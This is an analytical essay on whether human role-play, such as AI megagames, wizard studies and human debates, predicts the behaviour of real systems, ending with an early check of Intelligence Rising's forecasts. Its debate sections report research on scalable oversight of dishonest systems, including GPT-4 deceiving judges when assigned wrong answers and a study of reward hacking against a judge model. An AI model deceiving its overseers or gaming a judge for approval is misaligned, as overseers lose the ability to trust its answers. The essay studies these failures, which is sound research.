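The Endgame, a 2026 game by D. Scott Phoenix, gave the AI a team of three. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a trial run in Berkeley that its author, a game designer, attended. About 40 people played three rounds in teams such as OpenAI, the US government, investors and the public, and a game master decided the results. The United States and China went to war early on. The team representing the public spent two rounds complaining, then attempted some kind of coup against the US government, but the game ended before anyone knew whether it had succeeded.

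The players were also unsure what the AI team represented. Some thought it was a superintelligence acting on its own, and others thought it was people misusing powerful models whose safeguards they had removed. Arrests might stop the people but would do nothing about a superintelligence acting on its own. Unless everyone knows which kind of threat is possible, it is hard to judge whether a team that called the police made a mistake. Uncertainty about who is behind an attack can be a good test, as it was in RAND's game, but only if the organisers know the answer.

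The designer proposed a new version in which the AI players would start as spectators and gain abilities as companies released better models. Each model would earn its company money, which would tempt companies to release it, but it might also become dangerous. Only the AI team would know how capable it was, so the other players would find its progress hard to judge. Eventually the AI would become almost unstoppable unless the whole world united against it. Because these rules would guarantee that waiting is dangerous, players who responded late and lost would learn about the rules rather than about AI.

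A commenter on the post suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could think and act faster than the other teams. Another commenter, who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game, felt they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures game. In both games, the results of creative strategies depended on quick rulings by a busy game master, and the commenter wished they could trust those results to be accurate.

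Those rulings are hardest to challenge when they concern the AI, because no one at the table has worked with a superintelligence. A former official can object if the game master lets a president do something illegal, but a ruling about what a superintelligence could do will usually stand. The game master could at least write down each ruling about the AI and the reason for it, then ask several people with different views on AI whether they would have decided the same way. If changing one doubtful ruling would have reversed the result, the players have learned which assumption to investigate next.

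## Do findings hold when the machine replaces the person?

Nobody can yet compare the moves of a person playing the role of a superintelligence with those of a real one. For simpler systems, researchers have made the comparison by running the same task both with a hidden person in the machine's role and with working software.

### A physics tutor with and without a wizard

ITSPOKE, a spoken tutor from the University of Pittsburgh, taught basic physics by asking questions and marking the answers. *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) compared two groups of students who used it. A hidden person, the "wizard", marked the answers of 21 students, and software marked those of the other 25. The wizard only decided whether each answer was right or wrong. The program produced the tutor's words and voice for both groups, and nobody told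 the students when a person was involved.

The software got 19% of the students' words wrong and marked 87% of the answers correctly. In most of its marking mistakes, it rejected a right answer and gave the student an unneeded explanation. To stop these explanations from distorting the results, Thomason and Litman compared only answers to the same question. They had 3,576 answers to 111 questions.

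They measured ten features of the voice, such as pitch and duration, and 69 categories of words. At least one feature differed between the groups on 61 of the questions, which accounted for two-thirds of the answers. Students with the wizard tended to speak in fuller sentences. When the tutor asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the wizard said "they are opposite" and three said only "opposite". Two students with the software gave the longer answer and eight gave the shorter one. Some students also spoke to the software unusually slowly and clearly, and one took almost four seconds to say "yes".

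The two-thirds figure probably overstates the difference. With 79 features tested on each question at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about four differences per question. Thomason and Litman ignored features that also differed between randomly formed groups, but this removes only some of the chance differences. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing. Students with the wizard used more pronouns on all ten questions where pronoun use differed, and students with the software took longer on 18 of the 19 where duration differed. But the same few dozen students answered all the questions, so a few talkative people in one group could have influenced many of these results.

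Thomason and Litman suspected that students became curt because the software's mistakes had shaken their confidence in it. If so, a wizard who deliberately marked 13% of answers wrongly might have received the same short replies. They suggested trying deliberate errors, and expected the difference between the groups to be small at first and to grow during a session.

Developers often use recordings from wizard studies to train the software that replaces the wizard, so differences like these can affect the finished product. Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, trained programs to detect when a student sounded unsure, then tested them on 53 users of the automated tutor. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the program trained on 1,911 answers to the automated tutor scored 58.8%, and one trained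 on 1,812 answers to a wizard scored 56.7%. A program trained on 6,561 answers from an earlier wizard study, which used slightly different lessons, scored only 53.8%.

Drummond and Litman did not test whether these gaps could be due to chance, and a two-point gap is small. But adding the automated recordings to the large wizard set also helped more than adding the new wizard recordings did (65.8% against 63.5%). So a developer with thousands of wizard recordings would do well to collect a few from the real system before training the final version.

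### Did the students still learn more?

The tutor's developers also wanted to know whether extra explanations would help students who had answered correctly but sounded unsure. They first had a wizard recognise the uncertainty. *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reported that students learned significantly more when the tutor responded to their uncertainty.

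The result only partly held when software replaced the person. In *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (2011), Forbes-Riley and Litman found that students who used the automated version did better than two comparison groups, but the advantage was significant only for some students. The main problem was that the software often misjudged whether students were unsure, so they received less extra help than intended. When it recognised uncertainty correctly and responded, students did significantly better at that point in the lesson.

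The wizard study was therefore right about the teaching method, but it could not show how well a machine would recognise when to use it, because the wizard had made that judgement. The wizards in Gmeiner's design study similarly decided when to interrupt.

A later experiment found no reliable benefit for students as a whole. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, gave 67 students one of three automated tutors. One ignored their state of mind, another responded when they seemed disengaged, and the third responded to both disengagement and uncertainty. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

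Learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

A student who went from the average starting score of 50.4% to the average final score of 74.7% would have gained 24.3 of a possible 49.6 points, or 49%. The mean gains were 46.6% for the basic tutor, 51.4% for the one that responded to disengagement and 53.2% for the one that responded to both. These differences could easily be due to chance.

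Men gained more from the tutor that responded to disengagement than from the basic one (62.2% against 38.7%), while women showed no significant benefit from either addition. In an earlier wizard study, only women had benefited when the tutor responded to uncertainty. The two studies tested different kinds of help, and some groups in the later one had as few as seven people, so the difference between their results may mean little. A developer could not have assumed from the wizard results that the automated tutor would help a whole class.

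### An android with two kinds of operator

*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with ERICA, a Japanese android. ERICA either listened sympathetically while people talked about subjects such as food and travel, or gave them a practice job interview. A hidden operator ran 109 listening sessions and 29 interviews, and software ran 100 listening sessions and 44 interviews.

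Elmers and colleagues divided the users' speech wherever someone paused for at least a fifth of a second. Users spoke faster and laughed more with the operator in both settings, but other differences changed direction:

| Measure | Listening: software | Listening: operator | Interview: software | Interview: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a stretch of speech (characters) | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
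| Stretches with a filler such as "um" | 26.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Stretches with a listening signal such as "mhmm" | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but some were tiny. In the listening sessions, the average lengths differed by less than one character, while individual stretches typically varied by about nine. With more than 40,000 stretches, even a trivial difference can pass a significance test, especially if the test treats the nearly 200 stretches from each session as independent. The differences in laughter and in the interviews were larger.

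ERICA's loudspeaker played the operators' own voices, while the software used a synthetic voice. Users may have laughed more with the operators because they heard a real human voice, or because the operator was funnier, quicker or better at understanding them. The topics also varied, and the sessions took place over several years, including the Covid-19 pandemic. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if software replaced only the operator's understanding.

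It does show that developers can't apply one correction to all their wizard data. If they lengthened users' expected answers because people had said more to an operator in the listening sessions, their forecast for the interviews would be worse.

### Taking away one ability at a time

When a person and a program differ in several ways at once, it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions* (2006), Levin and Passonneau proposed replacing the wizard's abilities with the planned system's resources step by step, and measuring how the conversation changed each time.

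They planned to test this with a telephone service for a New York library that lends Braille and audio books. In the first condition, the wizard would see the caller's words only as the speech recognition and language software interpreted them, but could respond freely. In the second, the wizard would also have to choose from the program's list of actions, such as asking for an author's name. In the third, the program would choose the actions. The researchers would then improve the program and run all three conditions again.

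Suppose callers got the book they wanted in 90% of calls with the freer wizard, 85% with the more restricted wizard and 55% with the program. A person could do well with the list of actions, so the developers should work on how the program chooses from it. If the figures were 90%, 60% and 55%, even a person would struggle with the list, so the developers should add to it.

Levin and Passonneau described a plan but had no results to report. The plan leaves out an ordinary wizard who can hear the caller, so it would not measure how much a person is helped by tone of voice or by words the recogniser missed. Adding that condition would be useful for the physics tutor too. If students became curt when the person marking their answers had to read the recogniser's text, recognition errors would be a likely cause. If they became curt only when software did the marking, the developers would examine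 the marking software instead.

### The assistant that kept its staff

Facebook ran a commercial service that depended on people in a similar way, although it did not hide them. In August 2015 it introduced M, an assistant in its Messenger app that could book a restaurant or buy a present, for example. Software handled what it could, while staff supervised it and did the rest. Their work was also meant to train the software to do more. M never went beyond a trial with a few thousand people, and Facebook closed it in January 2018. It kept a simpler automated feature that suggested actions during conversations.

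M is decent evidence that some people wanted an assistant that could handle almost any request. But M was free, so their requests don't show what they would have paid. If each request took six minutes of a worker's time at $20 an hour, it would cost $2, and a user who made five requests a week would cost $520 a year in labor alone. Someone who asks a free assistant to find a birthday present might not pay $2 for the help.

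The trial was less encouraging about feasibility. A few staff can serve a few thousand users indefinitely, but a company can't offer the same service to hundreds of millions unless software takes over most of the work. Good human help may make this harder, because a user whose restaurant booking went well may next ask for help planning a wedding. The software then has to learn a growing range of tasks, many too rare to provide much training data.

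Facebook may have had other reasons to close M, and the decision doesn't show what later software could do. A company using such a trial to judge feasibility should record the share of requests that software completes alone each month. It should count hard requests separately, because the overall share can rise without any improvement in the software if users stop making difficult requests.

### People debating in place of AI

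M's staff did work that the company wanted software to do within a few years. Some safety researchers have asked people to stand in for much more capable systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either. Training would reward the system that persuaded the judge. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best way to win.

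Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that researchers could start testing debate with people as the debaters. Language models could not yet argue well, but much of the uncertainty was about human judges, who were already available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with the idea that debate helps only judges with some minimum level of ability. Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether human judges reach that level.

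The debaters have to know more than the judge, as a future AI system would, so researchers have usually let them read a text that the judge can't read in full. Researchers don't need to deceive the judge about who is arguing.

Trials with people in 2020 exposed a weakness of debate before models could debate well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a system trained through debate would be safe, and the argument still relies on an assumption about that weakness.

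In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 freelance writers read science fiction stories and argue for the right or wrong answer to questions about them. The writers supported each argument with one to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. They did better when they could see the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help further. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading.

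These writers had argued without seeing the other side's case, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added written counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the 16 best-performing judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. The judges still did no better than when they saw only the story and quotations.

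Debate did help in a more interactive experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judges saw only short quotations from the story. They could question the debaters, state their confidence after each round and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

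The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talked to one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. But when GPT-4 filled both roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why GPT-4 did not repeat the result

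GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also thought GPT-4 responded less well to its opponent's arguments. The honest side therefore often failed to use the evidence that would have exposed a lie.

GPT-4 also fooled the judge less often than human advisers did when arguing for the wrong answer (13% of the time versus 40%). Judges therefore had less need of an opponent to protect them from a dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lie poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

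The human debaters were closer than GPT-4 to the skilled, possibly dishonest systems that debate is meant to control. Someone who tested only GPT-4 might have dismissed debate too soon, and testing only people might have led them to recommend it for a model that couldn't yet debate well. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters several months into the project, and the mix of participants changed.

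In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from the same collection and again hid the story from the judges. The table shows why figures from these experiments can't simply be ranked.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
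| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | People | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations and brief access to the story |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | People | People | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations and limited access to the story |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 60% without help |
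| Khan and colleagues | Models | Weaker models | 76% | 48% without help |

(The figures for one round cover about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting.)

Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to good quotations, and their judges could skim the story. Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent makes an unreliable adviser safer to consult. A judge could benefit from the opponent even if a neutral selection of quotations would have worked as well. To find out whether it would have, someone would have to give Michael's judges the debaters' quotations without their arguments.

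### When the judge can see everything

Debaters had an obvious way to help with the stories, by showing the judge passages that were otherwise hidden. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used models as both debaters and judges, also tried debate on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the material. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems.

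In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate still helps in such cases. One model solved a programming or visual logic problem and defended its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison setup had no critic. Unlike Michael's advisers, the solver never had to defend an answer it knew the experimenters had chosen because it was wrong.

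Judges were scored on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so approving everything would earn a low score. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat objections as opinions without testing whether they were true. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate.

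Human judges can be careless too. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues found that the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. This suggests testing whether debate helps more when judges, human or machine, must check one objection against the quoted evidence before they give a verdict.

The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism provided almost all the benefit and that further replies made no measurable difference. Counter-arguments had similarly not helped Parrish's judges. But in a quarter of the wrongly judged human debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

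*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The models were trained on a judge model's verdicts on their answers, which risked teaching them to win approval with wrong answers. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Criticism then improved its judgement, and letting the answering model reply improved it further. With the normal judge, early tests had found no benefit from the reply. A longer debate may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

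### What carried over

The tutor's extra explanations still helped when software correctly recognised that a student was unsure. The benefit of debate to a judge who can't see the evidence also carried over from people to models, though a 2023 attempt with GPT-4 failed to reproduce it. In both cases, the human experiment had identified something useful before software could provide it reliably.

People did not reliably speak to software the way they had spoken to a wizard, and the tutor's benefit for students as a group did not reliably carry over to software either. Facebook did not turn M's human-assisted service into an automated one it could offer widely. The success of human debaters did not guarantee equally large gains on problems where the judge could already see everything.

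No one seems to have tested automated versions of Gmeiner's design assistant or Yu's cardboard robot in the same way, and important parts of debate are also untested. Irving, Christiano and Amodei called for experiments on moral questions where the judge is biased, but Michael's judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that such biases undermine the method. Access to a hidden story also doesn't give a person the abilities of a system that reasons better than the judge on every subject. Experiments with model judges, such as Elasky's, can't settle Irving and Askell's original question of whether people are good enough judges.

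## How accurate are forecasts made by role-play?

Researchers can check how accurately people play governments and companies by comparing the players' decisions with those that real governments and companies made. Most of the evidence comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, whose work Avin and colleagues cite in support of AI role-play.

### Students in real disputes

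In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, usually with the names changed. One of them, Zenith Investment, came from a television documentary about British Steel. Ten students played managers deciding whether to buy one new steel plant, two or none.

Each student read a description of their own role before reading about the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and improvised, usually for half an hour to an hour. They had a fixed list of possible decisions. At the end, each player marked the decision their group had reached, or the one they thought it would have reached with more time. A forecast was correct if it matched what the real parties had done.

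Other students read about the same disputes and picked the decision they thought most likely, without role-playing. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, who study how people should choose when the result depends on what others choose. The emails went to 558 addresses, and 21 game theorists sent back forecasts.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes and combined all the results. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

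| Dispute | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
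| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play forecasts were the most accurate in every dispute. The 105 role-play forecasts averaged 62% accuracy, while 101 forecasts by game theorists and 354 by students using their own judgement both averaged 31%, barely better than picking at random. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate the methods would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. More experienced game theorists were not more accurate. Those with less than five years of experience were right 38% of the time, and the others 29%.

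The averages imply that role-play removed 45% of the game theorists' errors:

Error reduction = (69 − 38) ÷ 69 = 45%

Green reports 47% because he calculated the reduction in errors separately for each of the eight disputes, then averaged the results, which ranged from 24% for the artists to 68% for the supermarket dispute. This method gives more weight to disputes in which the game theorists made few errors. Role-play beat them by only 15 percentage points on the Euphrates, but that meant 60% fewer errors. In the telephone takeover, a 40-point lead meant only 40% fewer errors, because the game theorists had got every forecast wrong.

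### Eight disputes, not 105 tests

The 105 forecasts are not independent tests of role-play. All 22 groups in the nurses' dispute, for example, read the same description, chose from the same list and had their answers compared with the same settlement. If the description hinted at the settlement, it helped all 22. Another hundred groups would give a more precise estimate of how students play this dispute, but not of how well role-play predicts the outcomes of other disputes.

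If the 105 forecasts had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for role-play's accuracy would run from about 53% to 71%. Treating the eight disputes as the sample widens it to about 45% to 79%. Even the wider interval assumes the disputes were chosen at random, which they weren't.

The ranking of the methods is more certain than the 62% figure. If role-play and game theorists were equally good, the chance of role-play coming out ahead in all eight disputes would be 1 in 256 (½ to the eighth power). Green reports this probability as 0.004, correctly counting disputes rather than forecasts.

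The average also depends on leaving out a dispute from the first set of experiments. In Panalba, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its drugs, and nobody played the consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Green dropped the case in 2005 because the parties never interacted, an argument taken from Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). The reason is sensible, but Armstrong gave it after the results were known. Adding Panalba to the eight disputes gives averages of 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists, so role-play is still clearly more accurate.

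Panalba is only one of the nine cases, but it is especially relevant to AI. A company board deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position as the board in Panalba, since most of the people who would bear the risk take no part in the decision. The evidence for role-play is therefore weaker for exercises without an opposing side, such as RAND's, than for those with one, such as Intelligence Rising.

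### Thinking about a role and acting it

People in a dispute are often told to imagine the other side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested whether this is enough to forecast conflicts accurately. They collected 101 forecasts about nine conflicts from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The participants thought about how each party would see the situation but did not act out the roles.

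The naval students' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the others' 33%, compared with 28% for random choice. According to Green and Armstrong, groups that acted out the same conflicts together were right 60% of the time.

One explanation is that a dispute has too many steps for anyone to work out in their head. A union's next demand depends on the employer's offer, which depends on what the employer thinks the union will accept. In a role-play, each player only has to answer the last thing someone said, so nobody has to foresee the whole sequence.

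Role-players also worked in groups, so discussion alone might have made their forecasts more accurate. But Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), found no sign that collaboration improved forecasts. A better test would have some groups discuss the dispute for an hour without taking roles.

The forecaster George Wright suggested that people already know a lot about conflict from their own lives, but see its relevance only once they are absorbed in a role. This is from a blog summary of his commentary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). If he is right, students can play an angry nurse because they have been underpaid or ignored themselves, but nobody has comparable memories of being an AI.

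Systematically comparing a dispute with similar past ones takes fewer resources than role-play, and experts who did this in Green's thesis were right 45% of the time. Someone forecasting whether two governments will agree to inspect each other's data centres could start with a list of past inspection agreements, then see whether a role-play adds anything.

### Objections to the experiments

Critics of the first results suggested that Green had picked disputes that didn't suit game theory. He chose three new disputes to resemble the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% in the earlier disputes to 39% in the new ones, but role-players still reached 63%. The role-players' advantage was about the same in the four disputes that game theorists found easiest as in the four they found hardest.

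Another doubt is whether the game theorists used game theory at all. They reported spending about 40 minutes on each forecast, and five economics students who read their explanations rated their use of game theory at 2.2 out of 10 on average. Green accepts that he tested game theorists' opinions rather than formal models. This weakens his case against game theory but doesn't lower the score for role-play.

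According to the blog summary, the economist Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play requires game theory. This may be true for the person who decides which parties and choices to include, but the students who made the forecasts did not need it.

Armstrong answered several reviewers who thought the samples too small or the procedure too loose. When he left out one dispute at a time, role-play still removed between 42% and 54% of the game theorists' errors. But Armstrong was not neutral, because he and his colleagues had run many of the early role-plays, and he had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with reviewers' concerns.

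Armstrong and Green both wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The people running the new sessions should also not know how the disputes ended. Green wrote several descriptions of disputes when he already knew the outcomes, and he briefed many players himself, so he could have unintentionally emphasised the facts that mattered.

### From pay disputes to AI

All of the parties to the disputes in these experiments were human. In a future conflict over AI, governments and companies will still be human parties, at least while people make their decisions, but the AI will not. A 62% success rate at predicting nurses and steel managers therefore doesn't measure how well a volunteer can predict a superintelligence.

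The disputes were also over, or at least well under way, when the descriptions were written, so the writer knew who was involved, what they wanted and what had happened so far. Someone writing an AI scenario set three years ahead has to guess all of this, so the players may portray a minister accurately in a crisis that never happens.

Players had to choose from a list, and in six of the eight disputes the experimenters wrote the list after the dispute had ended, so they could make sure it included the right answer. Even so, when five people compared the options with what had happened, most of them thought that no option fully matched the outcome in three of the disputes. A government facing an AI emergency will have no list to choose from, and it may make a decision that nobody writing a list beforehand would have included.

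Each experiment also tested forecasts of a single decision, while a strategy game involves a series of them. If players had a 62% chance of getting each of five decisions right, and the chances were independent, they would get all five right only 9% of the time. The final outcome of a long game is therefore a much less reliable forecast than the result of any one negotiation within it.

AI games usually involve more parties as well. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students have acted out the choice of a presidential candidate since 1908. Up to 1984, they named the right person 13 times out of 18. This is a rare record of role-play forecasts that were made before the event and include the misses. But in the 12 contests that had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. Armstrong concluded that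 role-play had no advantage with so many parties.

The experiments give the most support to short role-plays about negotiations that have already begun. For example, if two AI companies and a regulator were arguing over who may test a new model, ten groups could act out the next meeting, and the organisers could publish the results before the real meeting takes place.

People who use role-play to make forecasts should report how often each outcome occurred, because a less common one may still be worth preparing for. Armstrong and a colleague studied a negotiation over royalties between a journal's owners and its publisher. Role-play gave a 42% chance that the contract would end, compared with 12% from unaided judgement. Both methods made an agreement the most likely outcome, but the contract did end. Owners who had seen the 42% would have had good reason to look for another publisher.

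### What wargamers say about validity

Green's groups reached their own decisions, but most wargames have an adjudicator. Stephen Downes-Martin, who has chaired a military working group on the validity of wargames, calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" because everyone else has to act in the world the adjudicator's rulings create. His group distinguishes valid games from those that look valid but mislead the people relying on them.

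In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much an AI judge's rulings can vary. The judge set how high a die roll had to be for each of 378 actions to succeed, in nine scripted games about a security breach by AI agents. It then ruled on the same actions again, with the same die rolls. When the judge could set the required roll freely, 14% to 16% of the outcomes changed. Only 3% to 6% changed when it started from a rulebook figure that it could adjust.

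Human adjudicators may be more or less consistent than these AI judges, and consistent rulings can still be wrong. But much of the variation did not show in the totals. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successes changed by only eight. A reader given only the success rate would not learn that the story had changed. Epstein also found that one of the exercise's published conclusions rested on just 15 rulings.

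Players also know it's only a game. A student who calls a strike loses no wages, and Armstrong thought some students might not have taken it seriously. They still predicted the real decisions far better than people who only thought about those decisions, so knowing it's a game doesn't ruin a forecast about pay. That knowledge may matter more when the real decision would be terrifying, such as whether to launch missiles or deploy a dangerous AI.

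Adding costumes and control rooms may not make the forecasts more accurate. Armstrong found little evidence that elaborate role-plays are more accurate than simple ones, and thought organisers should spend the money on more sessions. He suggested running about ten sessions, half of them with a second description of the situation in case the wording of the first influences the players.

Running a game only once is risky even when the method works well. A single group had an 18% chance of wrongly forecasting the nurses' dispute and a 71% chance of wrongly forecasting the artists' dispute. When Green used the groups' most common decision as the forecast, it was right in seven of the eight disputes. Most organisations that play an AI strategy game see only one ending, so they cannot know whether another group would have reached it.

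The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, gave as a reason for playing that an opponent can do something nobody had thought of. People cannot list things that would never occur to them, he pointed out, however careful or imaginative they are. This benefit has little to do with accuracy, and Green's experiments could not measure it because his players had to match their decision to an option that someone had already thought of.

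A game can turn up only possibilities that someone in the room thinks of, and the adjudicator may still rule them out. To measure how much games add, researchers could ask players before the game to list every important move they expect, then count the moves made in the game that were on nobody's list.

### Warnings that came true

Supporters of wargames often mention warnings that leaders ignored. Armstrong, drawing on the journalist David Halberstam, describes a role-play in which senior American officers tested plans for bombing North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was the best option. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed.

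The officers were right about the strategy that the government tried. Nobody can check their judgement that not bombing would have been better, because the government never tried that. The case also can't show how often such games are right. That would require a complete record of the games, including those that recommended bad plans and those that warned of disasters that never came.

People retell the successes because a correct warning that leaders ignored makes a good story. Green's 2002 paper opens with another such story, in which executives at a New Zealand electricity company dismissed a role-play of their new market that turned out to be accurate. Suppose 100 games each give a warning and 20 of the warnings come true. If historians write about ten of those 20 but only one of the 80 false alarms, readers will know of 11 games and think that role-play is right 91% of the time, when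 the real figure is 20%.

### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

Playing out a scenario may make players more confident that it will happen without making it any more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

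Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and thought they were more likely to catch it. Others tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about those symptoms.

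An AI game could lead players to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. A war over Taiwan is easy to picture, so acting one out may make it seem more likely than it is. A slow loss of control through thousands of minor decisions is harder to act out, and players who try and fail to imagine it may dismiss it too quickly.

Experts have this problem too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada or Japan. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas, were more prone to this error than those who relied on one big theory, probably because they found more of the scenarios believable.

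For example, an expert might begin by giving a province a 10% chance of leaving its country, a 20% chance of winning more powers and a 70% chance of staying as it is. A detailed story about each of the first two outcomes might raise those estimates to 20% and 35%. If the expert leaves the third at 70%, the total is 125%. Anyone who saw only the estimate for independence would think the expert had learned something.

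These experiments don't contradict Green's, because he counted the decisions that many groups reached rather than asking players how likely those decisions felt after a single exciting session. Organisers of an AI game who want to use the players' opinions as forecasts could ask the players for the probability of every possible outcome before and after play, and check that each set adds up to 100%. They could also have some groups play a version with a different ending. If each group comes away thinking its own ending is the most likely, the change in opinion comes from the story they acted out.

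## Have the AI games anticipated what happened?

Green's students were forecasting decisions that someone had already made, whereas the AI games are about events that have only partly happened. But people have played Intelligence Rising for years, and the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, so by December 2026 enough had happened to check some of their claims.

A fair test counts hits and misses only among claims written down in advance. That excludes much of the material from Intelligence Rising, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues first published their list of recurring storylines in October 2024, when they already knew about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rush of investment that followed. A hit is also weak evidence that playing the games helps if a well-read person who had never played one would have made the same forecast.

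The annual State of AI Report gives a rough idea of how accurately well-read people predict AI developments. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following twelve months, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate was 48%, or 57% counting partial successes as half. Forecasters can raise their success rate by choosing easier predictions, so it is only a loose standard for judging a game.

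### Intelligence Rising against events

The designers' clearest success was the game's pace of AI progress. They intended the order of the advances to be realistic but deliberately made them come faster than they expected, and that pace turned out closer to reality than their own estimates. The shorter timescale also surprised players and kept the politics familiar.

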